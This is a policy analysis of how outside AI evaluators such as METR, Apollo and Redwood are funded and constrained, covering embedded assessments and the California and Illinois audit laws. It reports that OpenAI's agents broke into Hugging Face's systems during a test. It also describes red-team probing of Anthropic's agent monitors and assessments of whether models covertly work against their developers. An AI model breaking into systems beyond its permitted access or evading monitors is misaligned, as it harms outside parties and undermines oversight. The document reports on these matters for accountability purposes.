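There is little direct evidence on how payment changes an evaluator's work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated an evaluator that collects fees from AI companies. A company that paid could better predict what a new test would reward, because the simulation replaced 70% of its initial guess about the scoring with the hidden scoring weights. An index of market concentration, which rises as a few companies gain larger shares, rose by 0.041 when simple rules controlled the simulated companies, a difference that could easily be chance. It fell by 0.029 in two runs when language models controlled them. Because the results went in opposite directions, the simulation cannot show whether payment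 entrenches the leading companies.

The same work cites research by Singh and colleagues on a case of privileged access, in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many versions in private can publish the score of whichever one scored highest by chance, even if it pays the site nothing.

### Who may review METR's reports

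METR labels each of its model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Its paper *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations, of which 12 were partnerships, all with American developers. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run. METR does not need permission to evaluate models released this way, but the models it most wants to examine are usually private.

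In a partnership, METR usually sees confidential material, and the developer has a say in how much of it becomes public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) inside AI companies. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

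A company that can redact a report could remove its most damaging evidence. METR guards against this by telling readers when a redaction matters. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, no company redacted further information important to its conclusions. Readers who believe METR can therefore tell that nothing else important is missing, without learning what the companies removed.

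METR was more open about its review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. When METR updated its review to take account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, it published both versions with an appendix on how they differed, so readers could check whether its opinion had softened (METR, 2026).

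METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they use codenames. This protects developers from leaks and probably makes them more willing to grant access, but it also makes outsiders unlikely to hear about an evaluation that a developer cancelled or kept private.

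### Apollo Research and Redwood Research

METR's promise not to take payment does not bind other evaluators. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 before their release. Redwood Research, a non-profit, works on techniques for making AI systems safe. AI companies rely on it to test whether their safety methods work, according to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

Redwood's finances show how uneven an evaluator's income can be. According to the blog post, which cites Redwood's tax filing, its revenue was $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The post presents this as a sign of fragility, but the drop in revenue may reflect accounting rather than a loss of funders, since under American rules a charity often records a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. At the 2024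 rate of spending, $6.5 million would last a little over two years, so Redwood could refuse a developer's offer for a while but would need a new donor before long.

More is publicly known about who controls Apollo's findings than about who pays for them. Under an agreement of November 2026, Apollo will publish two reports on its work inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are close to METR's practice. On paper, they are stronger than a general promise of independence because they give Apollo a specific ground for refusing a request.

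### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

An evaluator that refuses company money can still have ties to a company through its donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder in AI safety, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of its money. Karnofsky used to lead Open Philanthropy. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

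An evaluator hoping for a grant might hesitate to embarrass a company so close to the funder's former leader. However, Karnofsky no longer runs the funder, and his marriage does not give Anthropic a vote on its grants. Donors motivated by fear of advanced AI also have good reason to want harsh evaluations.

The tie does not affect every evaluator equally. Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. METR does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but it says it has "many others" that it does not name. If the tie did influence evaluators, those funded by Coefficient Giving should treat Anthropic more gently than they treat OpenAI, and more gently than other evaluators treat Anthropic. Outsiders could look for that pattern if several evaluators tested both companies' models in the same way.

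Evaluators may soon receive more money from the sale of shares in AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Once a company's shares trade publicly, employees can sell theirs more easily, and some may give the proceeds to AI safety groups.

METR's rule would stop developers' employees from giving to it directly, but the published sentence does not mention former employees who kept their shares or investors who never worked for a developer. It is also unclear how the rule applies to pooled funds, where managers choose the recipients. METR receives money from two such funds, run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Suppose an Anthropic engineer gives $5 million to one of these funds, and its managers later grant $1 million to METR.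 The engineer did not choose METR, but part of the grant would still come from an Anthropic salary or shareholding. METR could ask the funds to keep employees' money out of its grants.

### Who has the last word before release

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers handled outside testing. It relied partly on the companies' answers to a survey, so some of the terms below come from the companies' descriptions rather than from published contracts.

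| Developer | What outside evaluators could publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own findings, after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them |
| OpenAI | Findings from before release needed its approval, but evaluators could freely publish independent tests of released models |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish mentioned; company staff rated the severity of harms and wrote the reports |
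| xAI | Their own findings, after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own findings, without company approval, once the model was out |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned |

Z.ai appears to offer evaluators the most freedom. However, its evaluator was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry and so was not fully independent, despite its formal freedom from Z.ai.

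OpenAI had the final say over what its system card included about an outside evaluation, though it first let evaluators check its summary for factual accuracy. METR separately published its full report on GPT-5. An evaluator's report is therefore a better source for its own view than the developer's summary, which is all readers have if the evaluator publishes nothing.

The timing of a test also limits what it can change. OpenAI's outside safety tests finished after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff, so they could still have delayed the public release but came too late to prevent accidents inside the company. xAI said its outside tests finished before broad internal use. It also gave at least one evaluator more than five weeks of continuous access, while the longest period at OpenAI was under three weeks.

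### The Hugging Face investigation

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let researchers from METR and Redwood into its offices to investigate the agents' behaviour, and METR published the result on 26 August. METR's *Featured Research* labels the investigation a partnership and states that METR does not accept compensation for this kind of work. The statement does not cover Redwood, so it leaves open whether anyone paid Redwood.

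OpenAI controlled how much the investigators saw. It had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. Reuters reports that the investigators received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators also could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

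The investigators had so much material that they handed substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR now lists Greenblatt on its technical staff. He deserves credit for admitting this, but it means that limited time, as well as limited access, weakened the report.

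OpenAI redacted non-public information from the draft. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. The changes in emphasis are harder to judge than the redactions, because a finding can stay in a report but carry much less weight if it moves from the summary to the body.

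METR and Redwood also disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators rarely put such anticipatory caution in writing, and it was present here even though METR took no fee for the investigation. The caution may have been right, since a harsher report could leave the public knowing less if it persuaded every other developer to keep evaluators out. But each developer benefits from that reasoning, and readers cannot tell how much milder it made this report.

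### From pledges to contracts

The investigation was an early example of an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access to a developer's staff, documents and internal systems much as an employee would. Charnock and colleagues call a METR exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 the first such assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

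In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access, and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The private negotiations went differently, according to Reuters. Two people familiar with them said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in some of the talks. Reuters also saw a type of contract that developers already use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

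Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that with new evaluators it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

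Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. If Faculty qualifies for Anthropic's exception for new evaluators, Anthropic could approve Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, whose tasks differ considerably:

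| Assessor | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
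| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

People use the word "assessor" loosely enough to include Goodfire, whose researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work may do more for safety than a public report, but it is closer to consultancy than to outside scrutiny.

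Mother Jones argues that these terms fall short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it often approves the members of an assessor's team. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, but the limits it describes come largely from the announcements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the terms fall short, but he calls the four assessors credible and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily.

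Apollo's terms for interviews are the most restrictive part of its agreement. It cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a manager had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could report this after finding the gap in the system's logs. If OpenAI withheld the logs and declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

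There is a reasonable case for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it relies heavily on OpenAI's goodwill, particularly because the company also chooses whom Apollo interviews. Some employees may also be nervous about speaking freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

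Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms, under which evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. Developers could redact only sensitive information, and evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody else resolved them. Apollo's agreement comes close to these recommendations on redaction, but it covers a four-month project with two reports rather than continuous oversight.

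They also suggest cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator's former staff could not take certain jobs, to protect trade secrets. If these covered jobs at the company under assessment as well as its rivals, they would also reduce a conflict of interest. METR competes with developers for researchers, and someone who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a personal reason to go easy on it now.

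### Do evaluators legitimise developers?

Most critics of this system do not accuse evaluators of dishonesty. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms of an evaluation whether they pay for it or merely allow it. They say that as evaluation on those terms becomes normal, its purpose narrows to finding out what developers want to know. Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. She runs Humane Intelligence, another organisation in the field, so she has an interest in a system that spreads the work more widely.

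Hearing that METR tested a model can reassure people who don't read what METR concluded. METR has tried to discourage that impression, but few people who see its name in a system card will have read its statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In that statement, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements or guaranteed access.

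METR's published findings are the best evidence in its favour, though some are stronger than others. It ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, an awkward result for companies that sell such tools. However, the trial did not depend on access to a developer's secrets, so it is weak evidence of how METR behaves when it needs a company's permission. METR did use inside access to find the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, but Anthropic had invited it to look for them and benefits from learning of weaknesses before an attacker does.

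The Hugging Face report is a tougher test because it concerned an incident that had already embarrassed OpenAI. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, and OpenAI later signed a new agreement with METR. This suggests that one critical report does not necessarily end a relationship, although the investigators kept the risk of deterring developers in mind when they wrote the report.

None of this rebuts the complaint about legitimacy, because even an honest evaluation can give a developer more credibility than it has earned. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter from evaluators that sets minimum conditions for embedded work. It calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, among other things. An evaluator can cite such conditions, or a shared standard such as AEF-1, to justify turning a developer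 down. Evaluators would help the public more if they announced their refusals, because a system card does not list the organisations that declined to take part.

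## State-recognised AI auditors in California and Illinois

METR and Apollo Research work inside AI companies by invitation, and a company can stop inviting them. In 2026, Illinois and California gave outside assessors a legal role. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. California will decide which assessors count as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority recognises as competent to assess AI systems or developers.

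A law can require a developer to give auditors access to its files, whereas an evaluator invited by the developer has to negotiate for that access. It can also create a steady market for audits and give an auditor's report some weight in court. But in both states, the company being audited still chooses and pays the auditor.

### What the three laws require

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it goes a significant step further than the laws of California and New York because it adds a compulsory annual audit. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a Californian bill, also summarises the Illinois act's terms. The act applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual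 revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must give its auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and lists the audit team's conflicts of interest. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can read the report. The developer must post a "high-level summary" for the public within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

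The act lists subjects that a framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework, so the auditor mostly checks whether a company kept promises it chose to make. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, and a company that promised little could pass easily.

Kalkar and colleagues note that the Illinois act requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of developers but names no authority to recognise them. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for AI. In 2025 four business groups, including TechNet, called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing one of the Californian bills.

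California began by setting rules for the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom approved two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company "reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result.

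The second law covers more auditors but has weaker requirements. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the same agency. In the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registration looks more like a directory entry than a licence. An auditor has to pay a fee and supply its business details, certifications, operating procedure and a description of up to 500 words, but it does not have to pass a test.

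Registered auditors must follow rules of conduct. They cannot audit a system that they helped to build, or assign anyone who, as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months, had a material role in the work being audited. They also cannot stop their staff from reporting violations to the attorney general. Reasonable pay from the client does not count as a conflict "by itself", and licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final ban covers only people still working on the audit, so they can apply for a job with the company as soon as that work ends.

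| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the state recognises | Auditors with expertise in AI risk | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law | Nobody |
| Starting date | Criteria due by January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2028 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | No | Only if another law requires it | Yes, every year |
| Who pays | The company under assessment, at market rates | The company, at a reasonable rate | The developer |
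| What the public sees | No results | Registration details, but no results | A high-level summary |
| What a developer gains | Evidence that it can use in a lawsuit | An auditor it can lawfully hire | Compliance with the act |

Adam's Law already requires chatbot companies in California to undergo child-safety audits, and under AB 1405 the auditors will probably have to register from 2029. More laws requiring AI audits may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

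Under either Californian law, the public learns little about who funds an auditor. The registration details do not include owners, donors or clients. An IVO must report funding changes that bear on its independence to the agency and the Legislature each year, but SB 813 does not require a public list of funders. A parent could read an auditor's operating procedure in the registry without learning that one AI company supplied most of its income.

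### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 began as a much stronger measure. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises its successive versions. In 2025 the bill would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued the developer of a certified product over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

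If a chatbot gave a man dangerous medical advice and he sued, he would normally have to show that the developer had been careless. Under the 2025 version, he would also have had to overcome the certificate, which a private organisation had issued and the developer had probably paid for. That would have given every developer a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier.

The final law treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The developer can show the jury the audit, and the claimant's lawyers can argue that the auditor asked the wrong questions. A good report can still help the developer, but it no longer creates a presumption in the developer's favour. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which allows up to five IVOs, goes somewhat further by offering verified companies what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

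Lawmakers also removed a guaranteed place for civil society. The July 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to set standards, with two seats for AI businesses, one for civil society and one for workers' interests. The final law instead requires the agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate", and can invite them into the working groups but does not have to.

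### Who supported and opposed it

State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is an organisation that brings it to a legislator and campaigns for it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed Fathom as the source of the January version, in which IVOs had replaced the earlier certifiers.

The Assembly committee's July analysis lists supporters by name only and does not name Fathom's funders. A legislator who relied on it could not tell whether developers, auditors or philanthropists had paid for the campaign. Legislators would find it useful to know who funds any organisation that proposes a new market for private assessors.

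Fathom has also supplied some of the evidence that people want IVOs, which are its own proposal. Kalkar and colleagues cite its finding that 67% of Americans view IVOs positively. Quinnipiac University, which had no stake in the proposal, found that 86% favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" even if they slowed AI development, but people can want such standards without wanting private companies to check compliance.

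The bill had genuine civil society support. By 1 July its registered backers included Oakland Privacy, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Children Now, which had complained of loopholes in the child-safety measure that OpenAI backed. Another was Eticas, which audits algorithms. Auditors have a commercial interest in laws that give them official standing, and they have been open about their support. BABL AI, an audit company, has publicised its chief executive's testimony in favour of AB 1405.

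Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 813 at that date. TechNet, which has announced both companies as members, opposed the bill because it would add to a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity. This objection may have helped persuade lawmakers to drop the commission, but the record does not show why they did.

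Both developers publicly supported the Illinois law, the only one of the three that requires them to hire an auditor. This suggests that developers sometimes back outside checks even when they are mandatory. They also had some influence over the law's details. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI and others about auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets. Lawmakers also delayed the law by a year and clarified that it does not let private citizens sue.

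Some critics outside industry objected to who would control the Californian scheme. Encode, a group that campaigns on AI safety, wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the commissioners so that the governor could not dominate the commission. McNerney agreed to give legislative leaders two of the appointments, but the commission was later dropped.

Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that lawmakers are building this system around developers and catastrophic risks. The Illinois audit would not examine a school's tutoring software or an employer's program for sorting job applications. They also point to a draft federal bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and not on a chatbot that harmed teenagers one at a time.

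### Two auditors and one client

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff start using it. Last year the developer tested nine models on time and a tenth three weeks late. It invites two auditors to compete for its $1 million annual contract and asks each how it treats late tests.

The first auditor would report the late test as a material deviation. The second considers nine out of ten to be substantial compliance. Both views are defensible, and the developer hires the second. A year later the first auditor, which needs revenue to pay its staff, bids again and describes its approach as "more proportionate". The public summary now looks better, although nobody has lied and the developer has not changed how it tests its models.

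California's ban on tying fees to results would not prevent this, because the second auditor gets the same $1 million whatever it finds and is rewarded for leniency with next year's contract. Barring auditors from owning shares in the developer would not help either, since the first auditor softened its approach without owning any.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, until ratings no longer reflected the risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. AB 1405 would stop auditors from reviewing systems they had helped to design, but it would not generally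 ban them from selling other services to the same client. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate.

Auditors also have reasons to be strict. One that approves a model shortly before a disaster could lose its reputation and its other clients, and California can remove it from the registry. But a disaster may never come, or may come years later, whereas the contract is up for renewal every year. Reputation also encourages strictness only if outsiders can compare auditors' judgements, which is difficult when they see a summary in Illinois and often nothing in California.

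### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues would let companies keep paying but take away their choice of evaluator. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a scale that reflects the amount of work and the size of the company.
2. An oversight body decides which IVOs qualify, and for what kinds of work. An IVO that can assess classroom software would not automatically qualify to assess hacking skills.
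3. A fund administrator collects the fees. It sits within the oversight body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs take part.
4. IVOs bid for each job by submitting a plan of the questions, methods and evidence they need. A committee with fixed terms compares the plans on quality first and on cost only among those that are good enough.
5. The company can object to the chosen IVO if it has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification. It cannot ask for a different one because it expects a harsh report.
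6. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work.
7. The full report goes to the company and the oversight body, and a short public statement gives the overall result and its limits. The administrator does not need the findings and does not receive them.

Suppose an IVO wins a $600,000 contract to assess a tutoring chatbot. It receives $200,000 when it finishes collecting data, $200,000 when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $200,000 when it delivers its final assessment. The total is the same whether the chatbot passes or fails, and the IVO gets no bonus for finding more faults, since that would give it a reason to exaggerate.

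For a similar reason, the administrator learns only that the work is finished, not what the IVOs found. If it knew which IVOs had been harsh, it could more easily steer the next contract towards a gentler one, perhaps after complaints from the companies whose fees support the fund.

This separation would be hard to maintain. Someone has to confirm that the IVO followed its plan before the final payment is made. The oversight body could do this and tell the administrator only that payment is due. But the administrator would also choose the panel that reviews disputed findings, and companies mostly dispute findings they dislike, so it could often guess which IVOs had been critical. It would also be in the same organisation as people who had read every report.

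A fund would free an evaluator from any one developer, but not from the industry as a whole. If a few companies paid nearly all the fees, they could lobby together for lower ones. Kalkar and colleagues would have a public body approve the fees and budget, which would make such pressure more visible but expose the fund to political influence. They want more research on political and ideological conflicts, which they find harder to detect than financial ones. The fund would also have to choose from a small pool of evaluators who share schools of thought and social circles with developers' staff.

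They do not estimate the scheme's cost, and they acknowledge that most of the institutions it needs do not yet exist. The fund could pay Humane Intelligence, where two of the four work. Their idea may still be sound, but evaluators, like developers, would have an interest in the fund's size.

### Other proposals for pooled funding

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund, to which leading developers would contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare with the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and no assessor could stay with the same company indefinitely.

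Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the first contributors and provide the initial money. That would be quicker than waiting for a law, but the forum is an industry body, and its members would be setting up the fund that pays their own assessors. A developer that disliked the first results could stop contributing. One that never joined would save as much as $50 million and still benefit if the fund improved public trust in AI. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that undergo credible assessments, but concede that AI risks may be too large and too global for this to work easily.

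Anthropic accepted the principle in a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes. The framework suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators could remain "financially independent of any given developer". It also said that developers should "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator", which appears to let developers choose their own evaluator. If so, the lenient auditor in the earlier example would still win the contract, even if the $1 million came from a fund.

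Kalkar and colleagues also draw on existing schemes, each of which solves only part of the problem:

- American companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The fees pay for supervision of auditors, however, and companies still hire the auditors themselves.
- Drug companies have helped to pay for the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and they cannot shop around for another reviewer. This works because a government agency makes the decision, and no American agency has that role for AI models.
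- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a company and make the company pay. Such a review responds to a particular concern, so it would not replace routine tests before a model's release.
- Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company to add more.
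- Clothing brands pay into a shared factory safety scheme, the International Accord, on a sliding scale. It covers only brands that agree to join.
- The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the motor industry and the US government. One committee oversees its research and another reviews it, independently of the sponsors, but the model needs public money every year.

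The drug fee is closest to what Kalkar and colleagues want, because it is compulsory and companies have no say in who reviews them. California and Illinois could move closer to this model without replacing their laws. Illinois already charges developers a proportional fee to pay for running its act. It could raise the fee to cover the audits and assign the auditors itself.

### The White House accord

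On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues class it as self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and think it risks lowering the standing of independent verification organisations (IVOs).

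No court can enforce the accord, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking any law. In Illinois, a developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $3 million per violation, which only the attorney general can pursue. The maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for even the smallest company the act covers, so a large developer could afford it, but it would also have to explain publicly why it had broken the law. The accord could still be useful before 2028 if the signatories hire auditors early and publish the findings.

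## The tests used to tell an independent body from an industry one

From 2028, Illinois will require AI auditors to be "financially independent" of the developers that hire them. Someone will have to decide whether an auditor that earns an eighth of its income from one developer qualifies. Other institutions already make similar decisions. The EU sets conditions for groups that represent consumers in standard-setting, the World Health Organization (WHO) decides which non-profits to treat as businesses, and accountants have rules on who may audit a company. AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules.

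An organisation can pass one of these tests and fail another, because some are about whom it speaks for and others are about how it carried out a particular assessment.

### Tests that classify organisations

Annex III of EU Regulation 1025/2012 sets the conditions for ANEC and the three other organisations that the EU funds to take part in standard-setting. A consumer organisation has to meet three conditions:

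- It is a non-profit outside government and is independent of industry, business and other conflicting interests.
- Its statutes commit it to representing consumers in European standard-setting.
- Non-profit consumer organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries have given it a mandate to represent them.

Environmental and social organisations must meet equivalent conditions. The organisation for small businesses also needs a mandate, but it does not have to be independent of business, since it represents companies.

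A mandate is harder to fake than a mission statement, because a consumer group set up by an AI developer would need the backing of consumer organisations in 18 of the EU's 27 countries to get one. But a mandate is less reliable if the organisations giving it don't know who funds the group. Some groups joined OpenAI's coalition in California without knowing who was paying for it.

Annex III does not define independence or set a limit on company funding. A consumer federation that got 5% of its budget from a software company might pass or fail, depending on how officials interpret "independence".

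The WHO's Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, adopted in 2016, gives a fuller definition. It sorts organisations into non-governmental organisations, private-sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. The private sector includes companies, business associations and any body that is not "at arm's length" from its commercial sponsors. To be at arm's length, a non-profit must be independent of the sponsor and take no instructions from it. It must also be clear that the sponsor does not influence the non-profit's decisions and work, and that nobody could reasonably think it does.

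WHO staff examine an organisation's funding, board and affiliations before they classify it. The WHO's framework sets no numerical limit on company funding. A non-profit with business funding can still count as an NGO if its decision-makers are free of undue influence, though the WHO may refuse money from it for work on norms and standards. A charity can also be classified as a private-sector entity, as the WHO has done with the International Life Sciences Institute, the food industry's research charity.

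This test can detect influence that does not appear in the accounts, such as a company executive editing a charity's mission statement. But its results are hard to predict, because two reasonable officials could disagree about whether companies appear to influence a non-profit when company employees hold half its board seats.

### Tests for people who assess companies

American rules for auditors of listed companies also take appearances into account. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's general standard, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt the auditor's ability to be objective. More specific rules prohibit people who work on an audit and their immediate family from owning shares in the client, and prohibit fees that depend on the result. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans audit firms from selling certain other services,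 including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, to the companies they audit. It also requires the lead partner to hand over the work after five years.

The client pays the auditor, but a committee of the client's independent directors does the hiring so that managers cannot pick someone lenient. The rules set no general cap on how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client.

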